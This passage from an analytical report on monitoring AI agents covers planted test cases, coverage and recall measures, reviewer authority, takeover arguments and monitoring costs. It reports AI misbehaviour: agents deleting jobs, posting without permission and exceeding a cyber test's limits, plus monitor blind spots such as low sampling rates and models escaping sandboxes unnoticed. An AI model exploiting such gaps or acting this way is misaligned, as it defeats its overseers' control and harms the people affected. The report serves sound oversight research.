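The intrusion experiment used a basic version of this, in which two of the 52 alarms contained instructions to give a particular answer. One participant failed to follow them. Anthropic's swapped prompts are a better model for testing approvals, because the tester saw a dangerous command that could not run. Reviewers should know that planted cases exist but not which ones, and someone needs to keep a private list of them so that a planted case doesn't shut down a real customer's service. If catch rates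 fall towards the end of a shift, the deployer should shorten the shift or rotate the work. The same technique can test the whole monitoring system, including the automated checks.

#### Give reviewers authority to stop the system

A reviewer who finds a serious problem needs to be able to act before the investigation is complete. The supercomputing centre detected two-thirds of the successful attacks against it on the day they happened, but investigating an attack took 53 days on average. An AI agent could do a lot more damage in that time.

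If every alert stopped the agent automatically, the example monitor would interrupt about 55 harmless sessions for each bad one, so a reviewer should read the case first. The reviewer should then be free to pause the agent and suspend its credentials without asking a manager whose targets depend on keeping it running. A mistaken pause causes only some delay, so the company shouldn't punish reviewers for an occasional one. Stopping every copy of a model is a bigger decision and could require two people, as long as both are on call at all hours.

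The authority to stop the agents is useful only if the business can keep running without them. If the travel company has no other way to issue refunds, reviewers will hesitate to stop the agents even when they have good evidence. The company needs enough trained staff to handle urgent refunds by hand, and it should practise switching over to them.

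## Testing whether the monitoring works

A deployer can have good logs, automated checks and trained reviewers without knowing what share of bad sessions they would catch together. The most direct way to find out is to test the whole system, as well as the reviewers, with planted cases and follow each case until somebody acts on it. An assessor, such as a customer, insurer or auditor, should ask for six measures.

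| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of all AI activity that the monitor sees | The total may leave out use that nobody logs |
| Recall on planted cases | Share of planted bad cases that the monitor flags | Planted cases may be easier than real ones |
| False positive rate | Share of harmless sessions that the monitor flags | The rate changes with the kind of work |
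| Time from event to alert | Typical and longest delay before the first alert | Events that nobody detected have no delay to count |
| Time from alert to action | Delay until somebody pauses the agent or limits the damage | Opening a ticket may count as action |
| Share of alerts resolved | Share of alerts that end in a recorded decision | Staff can close alerts in bulk without reading them |

The assessor should ask for these figures separately for the agents that could do the most damage. A deployer that monitors 99% of its sessions may still not monitor the few agents that can change permissions.

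### Coverage and recall at two developers

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, estimated that only about 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview lists how much of its staff's AI use each monitor covered. One monitor read the model's output but not the prompt. For the most common agent tools, it checked every output that included extended reasoning. A more thorough monitor also read the prompts, but it sampled only 25% of the exchanges in which those agents took actions and 0.2% of other internal API traffic that showed signs of tool use.

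A low sampling rate matters less in a long session, because there are more exchanges to sample. If an agent takes 50 actions and the monitor samples each exchange independently, a 25% sampling rate is almost certain to include at least one, while a 0.2% rate has only about a 10% chance of doing so. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, points out that the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all happened in traffic sampled at 0.2%.

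Recall varied with the test cases. In April, the more thorough monitor flagged every synthetic record of dangerous or scheming behaviour and all five records that staff staged for an exercise. It flagged only five of the seven real records that staff selected as examples of reckless behaviour or security risks. Seven cases are too few to estimate recall reliably, but they are closer than the synthetic and staged records to what the monitor has to catch in practice.

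Faisal (2026), in *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks*, describes a study in which one monitor missed less than 1% of sabotage attempts in standard tests and up to 23% in harder ones. An assessor should therefore ask who wrote the planted cases and how much effort they put in. The date of the test also matters, because Anthropic regularly updated the filters behind its monitors without measuring the effect on recall.

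### How good parts make a weak whole

A bad session leads to action only if it gets through every stage of the monitoring:

share acted on = coverage × recall × reviewer accuracy

Suppose the example deployment's monitor covers 85% of sessions and flags 90% of the bad ones among them. Reviewers then recognise 80% of the bad sessions that were flagged. Together, the monitor and reviewers catch 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.80, or about 61%, of all bad sessions. If there are 100 bad sessions a day, about 39 lead to no action, even though every stage scores at least 80%.

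This calculation also helps a deployer decide what to improve. Raising the monitor's recall from 90% to 99% would be a major technical achievement, but it would increase the total only from 61% to 67%. Extending the existing monitor to the 15% of sessions it doesn't cover would increase the total to 72%.

The deployer can multiply the figures only if it measures each stage on the cases that reach that stage. If it tests reviewers on obvious planted cases but the real flags are subtle, the 80% figure overstates how well reviewers do on real flags.

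Anthropic's pipeline has an extra stage, a filter that discards 95% of the thorough monitor's flags. Researchers review about 50 sessions a week across both monitors. When staff planted five bad records in a day's traffic, the filter passed on four. A filter that passes on four in five would lower the example total from 61% to 49%. A monitor also flagged two real incidents in which Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but neither reached a researcher, probably because the filter concentrated on other kinds of risk. Anthropic had not tested how well the last stage, its follow-up investigations, would identify a misaligned model.

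*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) uses a similar chain of five conditions, each with its own indicator, for monitors that read a model's written reasoning. If several indicators get worse together, the earliest one in the chain shows where monitoring first failed.

### Time to notice and time to act

A deployer needs to measure how long the monitor takes to flag a problem separately from how long people take to act on it, because the two delays have different remedies. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to a case at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that. A faster monitor could have saved at most 15 minutes, while a faster decision could have saved most of the remaining time.

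In the March 2026 incident at Meta, an engineer asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague used an AI agent to analyse it. The agent posted an answer without permission, according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. The engineer followed the advice, which exposed a large amount of sensitive company and user data to employees who weren't authorised to see it. Public accounts give only the total time the data was exposed, which was two hours according to The Guardian (2026) and nearly two according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471*. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. It told The Guardian that no user data was mishandled and that a human could also have given bad advice.

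The two hours include both the time staff took to notice the exposure and the time they took to close it. If they noticed within ten minutes, Meta mainly needed a quicker way to reverse the change, but if they noticed after 110 minutes, it needed better detection.

The incident also shows why a deployer has to monitor more than its agents' tool calls. The agent's visible action was a forum post, and a person then made the harmful change. Requiring approval for the agent's posts might have prevented the harm. A monitor on data permissions could have detected the exposure whether a person or an agent caused it.

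Whether two hours is acceptable depends on how quickly damage builds up. The example deployment runs about 83,000 sessions in that time, so a fault in its refund agent could affect many customers before anyone paused it. An agent that deletes a database may finish in seconds, in which case only a check before it acts would help.

### Why zero serious alerts is weak evidence

OpenAI's internal monitor reviewed tens of millions of coding sessions without raising an alert at the highest level. The rule of thumb used earlier for random audits, called the rule of three, shows how much a result like this can prove. If serious events occur independently in a share p of sessions, the chance of seeing none in n sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing nothing:

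(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

The example deployment runs 30 million sessions a month. If a month passes with no serious alerts, the deployer can be 95% confident that the rate of detectable events is below one in 10 million sessions, or about three a month.

This bound covers only events the monitoring can detect. If the monitoring catches a share d of serious events, the bound on all serious events becomes 3 / (n × d). At the 61% in the earlier example, there could be up to about five serious events a month. If the monitoring catches 1% of a particular kind of misconduct, there could be up to 300. If it catches none, a month with no detections sets no limit. Nobody knows d for a kind of misconduct that nobody has seen or planted. The rule also assumes that the model and its work stay the same, so a month with no detections before an update is poor evidence about the month after.

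Anthropic has disclosed several cases in which a lack of alerts was misleading. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, about 133 million conversations with outside contractors ran without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of their flags. Anyone counting flags from that traffic would have found none for eleven months. Anthropic later checked the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

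The same commentary describes an employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored. One of the employee's agents deleted a large number of computing jobs, and staff found out when they noticed the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but can't confirm this without a record.

Another gap came from the search itself. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test records for cases in which Claude had reached real outside systems. The search found three cases but missed a set of records that, in August, revealed a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. The second result is much better evidence than the first because the search covered far more records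 and found all four known incidents again.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed that this was their best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

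They were much more critical of the evidence. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Because of examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic also makes a weaker claim about the most worrying case, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in general. The headings of its *Risk Report* (2026) describe catastrophic harm from known misalignment as "likely to be mitigated", but harm from this unknown kind as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Much of the report's argument therefore depends on a separate claim that severe misalignment of this kind is very unlikely to exist.

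The review had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Before the review came out, Anthropic had already expanded its offline monitoring to cover most other forms of internal agent use, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, dated 31 August. A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), says that in October six METR staff began to receive nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Such access could let outsiders plant cases and calculate coverage themselves, whether a company invites them or a law requires an audit.

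METR later used extensive non-public data to examine the report's section on AI systems automating AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Models are becoming harder to monitor

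Test results can also go out of date when a new model arrives. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI oversight was likely to change. A follow-up, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), found that many properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than expected. Both reports come from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests new models before release.

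One of these properties is that models write down their reasoning when they work on hard problems. The institute gave models mathematics problems without letting them write out any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Newer models were also better at controlling what their written reasoning contained when told to, but they struggled to keep this up over very long texts. The institute gave no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use.

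Stronger models may need to write down even less of their reasoning. Monitors could then lose evidence they now rely on, even if developers make some sacrifices to keep the written part readable. The small detector of reward hacking described earlier missed most cases when it couldn't see the agent's reasoning. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research in which monitoring could fail when the reasoning was the main clue.

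The institute also told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complex actions.

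The institute still considers monitoring useful, though it sees no sign that the trend will reverse without intervention. A recall figure measured on last year's model may therefore be too high for this year's. A deployer should rerun its planted cases before giving a new model the old one's permissions.

### Accidents, misuse and deliberate misconduct

The three targets of monitoring are accidents, misuse and deliberate misconduct by the model, and a deployer needs separate test results for each. In an accident, neither the user nor the model intends the harm, as when Mythos Preview deleted the wrong computing jobs. In misuse, a person uses a model for something harmful, such as making a weapon. In deliberate misconduct, the model itself pursues something its operator would forbid, and it may try to hide it.

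Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the limits of the UK institute's cybersecurity test in 9 of 43 runs. These actions affected real people and organisations. The case is hard to classify because the model had been assigned to retrieve a protected piece of data but went beyond what the testers had authorised. A monitor that looked only for a model with its own secret aims might have missed this.

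Many of the tools for catching accidents also work against deliberate misconduct, including protected logs, reliable identities for agents and a quick way to suspend credentials. Accidents also give reviewers regular practice at reading through sessions and stopping agents.

A monitor's recall on accidental mistakes is a much less reliable guide to its recall on deliberate misbehavior. An agent that makes a mistake usually doesn't try to conceal it, so its records are likely to show what happened. Accidents also tend to produce complaints or visible damage, which lets the deployer count some of the cases its monitor missed. If a model deliberately inserted a subtle weakness into a program, there might be no complaint for years.

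Monitoring for misuse is better preparation for catching a misbehaving model in one respect, because it already deals with people who adapt and hide. Developers also see many real attempts at misuse, which they can use to train and test new monitors. But many of these monitors look for dangerous subjects and links between accounts, which are little help in detecting a misbehaving model. Most estimates of the share of deliberate misconduct that monitors catch also depend on planted cases.

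### What this means for takeover

One argument that monitoring makes takeover harder is that current models are bad at hiding what they do. Rein writes that recent incidents left significant evidence in reasoning, logs and other records, which made them much easier to notice. A takeover would also probably require many actions, each of which gives monitors another chance to detect it. If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of being detected, five attempts would all go unnoticed only about 3% of the time. Once people detect one attempt, they can search for similar ones and restrict every copy of the model they control.

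Anthropic makes a related argument about copies of a model that decide independently whether to misbehave. Over many opportunities, the chance that the copies make exactly one attempt is at most about 37%. They are more likely to make either none or at least two. Anthropic concluded in April that its monitoring would probably produce evidence of egregious misconduct by its internal agents, with exceptions including deliberately poor work.

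These calculations depend heavily on misconduct occurring independently of which traffic is monitored. A deployer that monitors half of its traffic might catch half of the accidents, because accidents occur throughout the traffic. But if a model's misconduct all fell in the other half, the monitor would catch none of it, however many attempts there were. Anthropic acknowledges that its protections rely significantly on the model not knowing their weaknesses. Rein similarly points out that records help only if the agent can't interfere with them. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues more generally that people's ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do.

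On this evidence, monitoring probably makes takeover harder for models that are bad at hiding their actions, which seems to include most current ones. The evidence is much weaker for a model that could hide its actions reliably. METR's reviewers accepted that risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and that reason weakens as models become more capable. The case for low risk would then have to depend more on monitoring, which the UK institute finds is becoming harder to do.

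## Working out the cost and who is charged

The cost of monitoring the example deployment comes from logs, automated checks, human review, and the engineers who build and maintain the system. The table compares these costs with the $200,000 a day that the deployer spends on the model. The estimates are based on the assumptions that a small model checks every step, that reviewers cost $60 an hour and take ten minutes to dismiss a false alert, and that five engineers cost $250,000 a year each.

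The first column uses the $0.0003 per step that Felicia and colleagues paid for GPT-4.1-mini. That model cost 40 cents per million input tokens, according to the billing company Metronome, so $0.0003 paid for about 750 input tokens. The other two columns use 10 cents per million input tokens, the price of Claude Haiku 5.5 in Anthropic's *Pricing* at the start of December 2026. OpenAI charged the same for GPT-6 Luna.

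| Daily cost | Older price, 0.05% false positives | Current price, 0.05% false positives | Current price, 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs, with each message stored once | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Small model checking every step | $15,000 | $3,750 | $3,750 |
| Human review of false alerts | $5,000 | $5,000 | $500,000 |
| Five engineers | $3,400 | $3,400 | $3,400 |
| **Total** | **$23,500** | **$12,250** | **$507,250** |
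| Share of the model bill | 12% | 6% | 254% |

At current prices, checking every step costs slightly less than the $3,900 that the rules-first cascade cost at the older price, so the deployer has less reason to accept the cascade's mistakes. The review cost covers only false alerts. The fuller plan, which also covers approvals, audits and planted cases, would take 120 reviewer-hours a day and cost $7,200.

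The current-price columns assume that Haiku 5.5 or Luna would monitor at least as well as GPT-4.1-mini. The deployer would have to test this, because some cheap models are much worse. On the larger StepShield test set, GPT-4.1-nano cost a sixth as much as GPT-4.1-mini but caught 24% of rogue runs instead of 62%.

### When false alerts cost more than the checks

A cheaper monitor can cost much more overall if it raises more false alarms. The next table applies StepShield's prices and false positive rates to the example deployment.

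| Monitor | Computing cost per day | False positive rate | Cost of reviewing false alerts per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, then GPT-4.1-mini | $3,900 | 44% | $4.4 million |
| GPT-4.1-mini on every step | $15,000 | 5.6% | $560,000 |
| o4-mini on every step | $20,000 | 0.9% | $90,000 |

Moving from GPT-4.1-mini to o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, adds $5,000 a day in computing and saves $470,000 a day in review, but recall falls from 95% to 88%. The saving is uncertain because o4-mini's false-alarm rate comes from one false alarm in 108 clean runs, and the true rate could be several times higher. A company would leave most of the cascade's alerts unread rather than spend $4.4 million a day reviewing them, and would miss some of the bad sessions they flag.

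At $60 an hour, a minute of review costs a dollar. The cost of false alerts per session, in dollars, is therefore:

false positive rate × minutes per alert

The small model's checks cost 1.5 cents per session at the older price and 0.375 cents at the current one. False alerts cost more than the checks once the false positive rate passes these levels:

| Minutes per false alert | Older price | Current price |
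|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75% | 0.19% |
| 10 | 0.15% | 0.04% |
| 60 | 0.025% | 0.006% |

As computing gets cheaper, false alerts make up a larger share of monitoring costs, because the wages of the people who review them don't fall with it. In October 2025, Anthropic's smallest model cost $1 per million input tokens, ten times the price of Haiku 5.5. OpenAI cut the price of an earlier Luna model by 80% in July 2026, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on its developer forum. Ten minutes of review costs $10, while an hour-long coding session with Claude Opus 5.5 costs 43 to 58 cents in Anthropic's worked example.

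Monitoring looks more expensive when the agent's own model is cheap. Suppose the agent writes half of each session's new text and the deployer uses prompt caching, a discount on text the model has already processed. At list prices, each session would cost about 16 cents with Opus 5.5 and half a cent with Haiku 5.5. Monitoring at $12,250 a day would then equal 8% of the Opus bill but two and a half times the Haiku bill. A deployer that budgets a fixed percentage of model spending for monitoring would leave its cheapest agents almost unmonitored, even if they could issue the same refunds as the expensive ones.

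The value of a session is a better guide to what a deployer can afford. eesel's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* advertises the company's own AI support service at $299 a month for 500 tickets, or about 60 cents each, with model use included. At that price, the example deployment would earn $600,000 a day and have $400,000 left after the model bill. Monitoring with few false alerts would take 3% of that, but monitoring with a 5% false positive rate would turn the profit into a loss of about $107,000 a day. If each session instead saved a company $20 of staff time, even monitoring with the 5% false positive rate would cost only 2.5% of the value.

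False alerts are much cheaper when the agent handles them itself. Anthropic reports that a false positive in Claude Code's auto mode leads to a single retry. One step in the example costs 0.4 cents, so retrying 200,000 wrongly blocked steps a day would cost about $800, compared with $2 million if people reviewed each one. Anthropic says about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto include a block. At the scale of the example, that would be too many for people to review. But a blocked agent that looks for another route may find a harmful one that the classifier doesn't check, so the deployer should still log every block.

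### Costs that grow with use

Storage, automated checks and false alerts grow roughly in line with the number of sessions. The work of building the logs, writing the rules and testing the monitors mostly doesn't. If fixed costs are F dollars a day, variable costs are v per session and there are N sessions a day, the cost per session is:

F / N + v

In the example at current prices, F is the $3,400 for engineers and v is about 0.9 cents.

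| Sessions per day | Monitoring cost per session | Share of the 20-cent model cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $3.41 | 1,700% |
| 100,000 | 4.3 cents | 21% |
| 1 million | 1.2 cents | 6% |
| 10 million | 0.9 cents | 5% |

Growing beyond a million sessions a day brings little further cost advantage. The table also somewhat overstates the advantage of size, because a large company often runs many kinds of agent and has to write and test separate rules for each. Round-the-clock cover is harder for small deployers to afford, because keeping one reviewer on duty costs $1,440 a day even if no alerts arrive.

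Small deployers can avoid hiring five engineers by buying a product whose maker spreads the cost of engineering over many customers. Datadog's *LLM Observability*, a tracing and evaluation service, is free for up to 40,000 model calls a month and then costs $160 a month for 100,000 with an annual commitment. If extra calls cost the same, a deployer with 1,000 sessions a day would pay about $80 a day. The example deployment would pay $80,000 a day, or 40% of its model bill. Hiring the engineers becomes cheaper above about 43,000 sessions a day, although Datadog's product would replace only part of their work. Datadog doesn't charge for recording tool calls, but it counts model calls made by evaluations, so an evaluation that used a second model to check every step would double the charge.

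Fixed costs also limit which savings are worth pursuing. Felicia and colleagues estimate that a cascade would save a company with 10,000 agents about $60,000 a year, a quarter of the assumed cost of one engineer. Srikumar and Nguyen write that most enterprises have not yet invested in the engineering that cascades need.

### What scarce computing capacity adds

The cost of a monitor also depends on how its chips would otherwise be used. Suppose a developer spends $2 to provide an hour on one chip and charges customers $6 for it. An hour of monitoring costs the developer no more than $2 if the chip would otherwise sit idle. If customers are waiting to use the chip, it costs $6, because the developer loses the sale.

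OpenAI's safety reasoning took up to 16% of total compute in some launches. At 16%, OpenAI gave up $16 of sales for every $84 it made if customers would have bought all of that capacity at the usual price. It gave up no sales if the capacity would otherwise have gone unused.

Developers' prices suggest how much timing matters. OpenAI and Anthropic both charge half price for requests that can wait, and on some models they charge double for faster service. In late September 2026, OpenAI charged 5 cents per million input tokens for Luna requests that could wait, 10 cents for standard service and 20 cents for faster service. Checking every step in the example would cost about $1,900, $3,750 or $7,500 a day at those prices. The highest price reflects partly the faster service and not just scarcity.

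A deployer can therefore save money by delaying some review. Having Haiku 5.5 read each finished session once, at about 8,800 tokens including instructions, would cost roughly $900 a day, or $450 at the price for requests that can wait. This is much cheaper than checking each step separately because the monitor doesn't keep rereading earlier steps. Checks on irreversible actions still have to run immediately, so they compete with customers' paid work when the service is busiest.

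### Who pays under each arrangement

Customers at first paid for Claude Code's action classifier, but Anthropic later began to take on the cost. At launch, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned customers that it might slightly affect their token use and costs. In August 2026 Anthropic stopped charging Pro, Max, Ultra and Team users for the classifier and said it planned to do the same for other customers. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a guide on a personal website, the change for Enterprise, API and cloud customers came on 19 September, when the check moved to the server by default.

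Some customers may still have to pay because of how their own networks are set up. If a company routes its traffic through a gateway that drops the request for a server check, Claude Code sends separate classifier requests instead. Anthropic counts these towards the token usage of Enterprise, API and cloud accounts.

When a developer absorbs the cost of monitoring, customers can't tell how much of the model's price goes toward it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model at $8 per million input tokens, down from $10 for its predecessor, with cybersecurity and biology safeguards included. False alarms still affect customers, since a flagged request may go to a less capable model.

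Deployers can also buy checks from their cloud host. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) set the price of content filters at $0.15 per 1,000 text units of up to 1,000 characters each. An average step in the example adds about 630 characters, which fits in one unit, so filtering every step would cost $7,500 a day. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing* gives a European price of about €0.26. Fixed-rule checks are cheaper, at $0.000025 per request in March 2026, according to Serverworks' *AgentCore Gateway + Policy の料金を整理する*. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) explains that customers can now run both at a gateway outside the agent's code, which makes them harder for an agent to avoid.

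Banks and other regulated companies often want to keep the data themselves. Anthropic has announced a service for these companies that divides the cost between Anthropic and the customer (Anthropic, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*). Anthropic runs automated detection free of charge on records in the customer's own cloud account, and the cloud provider bills the customer for storing and moving those records. Flags go to the customer's staff, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to staff the alert queue.

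In the example, storing 30 days of deduplicated records would cost only a few dollars a day. Reviewing the alerts would cost $5,000 even at the low false positive rate. Although the service is free, the customer would still pay the largest monitoring cost, and would therefore have a strong interest in the false positive rate of a detector that Anthropic controls.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a similar arrangement. Customers that use it have to set up their own storage and meet extra technical requirements, according to OpenAI's documentation.

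| Arrangement | List price | Daily charge in the example | Who holds the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer includes checks in the model price | No separate charge | Part of the $200,000 | Developer |
| Deployer pays for a monitor's tokens | $0.10 per million input tokens | $3,750 | Deployer |
| Deployer buys fixed-rule checks from AWS | $25 per million requests | $1,250 | Deployer, in its cloud account |
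| Deployer buys a content filter from AWS | $0.15 per 1,000 text units | $7,500 | Deployer, in its cloud account |
| Deployer buys tracing from Datadog | $160 per 100,000 model calls, with an annual commitment | $80,000 | Datadog, for the deployer |
| Developer checks records that the deployer stores | Free, plus cloud fees | A few dollars for storage, plus $5,000 for review | Deployer |
| Nobody monitors | Nothing | Nothing | Nobody |

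The division of costs also depends on who loses money when monitoring fails. The travel company holds the full trace of each refund and loses the money if a refund is wrong, so it has good reason to pay for that check. Anthropic can see misuse across many accounts and could suffer badly if someone used Claude to build a weapon, so it pays for the weapons classifiers. The studio that ran fake dating profiles would never have bought a monitor to detect its own deception. The people it deceived were harmed but had no contract with Anthropic and no access to the logs.

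A deployer can compare the cost of monitoring with the losses it prevents. At current prices and the low false positive rate, the example monitor costs $12,250 a day and flags nine of the ten bad sessions, which is about $1,360 per bad session caught. If every flag prevents the whole loss, monitoring saves the company money when the average bad session would cost it more than that. If the company bears only a tenth of the harm, the total harm per bad session must exceed $13,600 for monitoring to save it money. A company that counted only its own losses would have little reason to pay for detecting an attempted AI takeover, because nearly all of the harm would fall on other people.

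## What commercial demand pays for

Companies may pay for most of what is needed to detect an AI takeover attempt even if they have no interest in detecting one. Logs, automated checks and trained reviewers also catch ordinary mistakes, which cost companies money every day. People who expect wide commercial use to fund good monitoring are relying on this overlap between commercial and safety needs.

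### How ordinary mistakes could pay for safety

Suppose 1% of the example deployment's sessions contain a mistake that costs the company $30, such as a refund to the wrong person. That makes 10,000 mistakes and $300,000 in losses a day. Monitoring costs $12,250 a day at current prices with few false alerts, and each mistake it catches costs another $10 to review. If catching a mistake saves the full $30, the company gains $20 after review. The monitoring pays for itself once it catches 613 mistakes a day, or about 6% of them.

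Checking for misconduct as well would cost much less than building a monitor from scratch. The company could add 100 tokens to the small model's instructions, telling it to flag any attempt to change permissions, switch off logging or hide an action. Over 50 million steps, this would add 5 billion tokens, or $500 a day. If the longer instructions raised the false positive rate by 0.01 percentage points, reviewers would also have 100 more false alerts to dismiss each day, at a cost of $1,000. The extra check would therefore add about $1,500 a day to the cost of a system the company already pays for to catch refund mistakes.

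Customers also share the cost of developing the tools. Datadog spent $478 million on research and development in the second quarter of 2026 (Datadog, 2026), far more than any travel company could spend on monitoring its own agents. The prices of content filters and small models have fallen sharply. Wide use also gives engineers more failures to learn from.

This is a good argument, but it depends on companies buying tools that check how their AI behaves, and on those tools being useful against more than ordinary mistakes.

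### Revenue and acquisitions

Companies pay for monitoring software in general. Datadog's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $1.12 billion, up 36% from a year earlier. In the third quarter it reached $1.20 billion, up 35%, and about 4,860 customers were each paying at a rate of at least $100,000 a year, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Datadog Q3 2026* (2026).

It is much harder to tell how much of this money goes towards monitoring AI. Datadog reports a single revenue figure for all its products, including those that monitor ordinary servers and applications. If an AI company uses Datadog to check that its servers are running, that spending counts as "AI-driven" growth even though nobody is examining what the company's models do. Revenue also depends on how much customers use the service. Datadog's managers said that its largest customer had reduced its usage in the second quarter, according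 to StockStory's *The Top 5 Analyst Questions From Datadog’s Q2 Earnings Call* (2026).

Cisco's completed acquisition of Galileo is more direct evidence. Galileo's tools evaluate AI agents and block some of their outputs as they run. Splunk, a Datadog competitor that Cisco also owns, now uses Galileo's technology in a product called Agent Observability, which it advertises as a way to reduce inaccuracies, block harmful outputs and control costs. Cisco can sell this product to companies that already use Splunk, including many that would never have looked for a specialist supplier. This is how commercial funding should work if the argument is right, although one deal is weak evidence of the market's size.

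Datadog's purchase of Adaptive ML, a reinforcement learning startup, was different. The company wants to train AI agents that investigate and repair software faults. Using AI to monitor software does not necessarily improve the monitoring of AI itself. Vendors and analysts often count both as AI observability, which makes the market for checking AI behaviour look larger than it is.

The large cloud providers sell monitoring alongside the models they host, as AWS does with its content filters and paid logging. Other vendors build products that use the cloud providers' records. Tokenomics, a new Splunk product, takes data from Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for renting models, and from CloudWatch, AWS's general monitoring service. Splunk (2026) says this lets a company compare what each agent costs with business results such as customer satisfaction. Splunk planned a preview for December 2026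 and general release on AWS's marketplace for early 2027.

### What the spending surveys measured

In Cisco's 2026 survey of 2,050 IT operations and engineering staff in ten countries, 57% said their telemetry costs had "eclipsed the cost of the infrastructure being monitored", according to *Avoid the hidden costs of AI agents* (Gibson, 2026). Telemetry means the records that a system sends out about its own operation. *AI agents drive up telemetry costs, complicate network observability* (Dubie, 2026) describes the same result in terms of observability costs, which could also include analysis tools.

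The 57% figure covers all the infrastructure that these companies monitor, not just AI, and it comes from what employees said rather than from audited bills. In the example deployment, monitoring would cost more than the models only if it exceeded $200,000 a day, about 16 times the earlier estimate. A monitor with a 5% false positive rate would cost that much, but a good one would not. Cisco also sells products that it says control these costs, so it benefits when customers worry about them.

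Still, the survey suggests that telemetry bills are a real problem. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that half of the respondents' organisations had a surprise telemetry bill during the year. Splunk's general manager told Dubie that a production agent emits four to five times as much telemetry. If the vendor charges by volume, the bill could rise by almost as much. A company can reduce its bill by sampling its logs or keeping them for less time, but both make rare misconduct harder to find.

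Grafana Labs' *The State of Observability, 2026* (2026), another vendor's survey, covers 300 IT and engineering decision-makers in North America, Latin America, Japan and Western Europe. In the past year, 78% had increased their spending on observability, and 73% expected to do so again in the next. But 49% gave vendors' price increases as one reason, and a higher price doesn't buy more monitoring. Sixty percent said they needed wider coverage because AI-assisted development had given them more software to monitor, though that software may not contain any AI.

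Futurum, an analyst firm, also reports rising budgets and says organisations are funding AI observability as "foundational infrastructure". This is weaker confirmation than an independent firm's findings would be, because Futurum owns ETR, the research company that worked on the Grafana survey and on a similar one for New Relic, another observability vendor.

### How many companies monitor their agents

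*Announcing the 2026 Observability Forecast* (Young, 2026) reports on a New Relic survey of 2,575 respondents. A quarter of organisations have put agents into production with no monitoring, and another quarter either have no agents or don't plan to monitor them. Because the second group includes companies without agents, the figures don't show what share of agent users have no monitoring. The companies that do monitor could be doing anything from keeping a basic log to reviewing every session.

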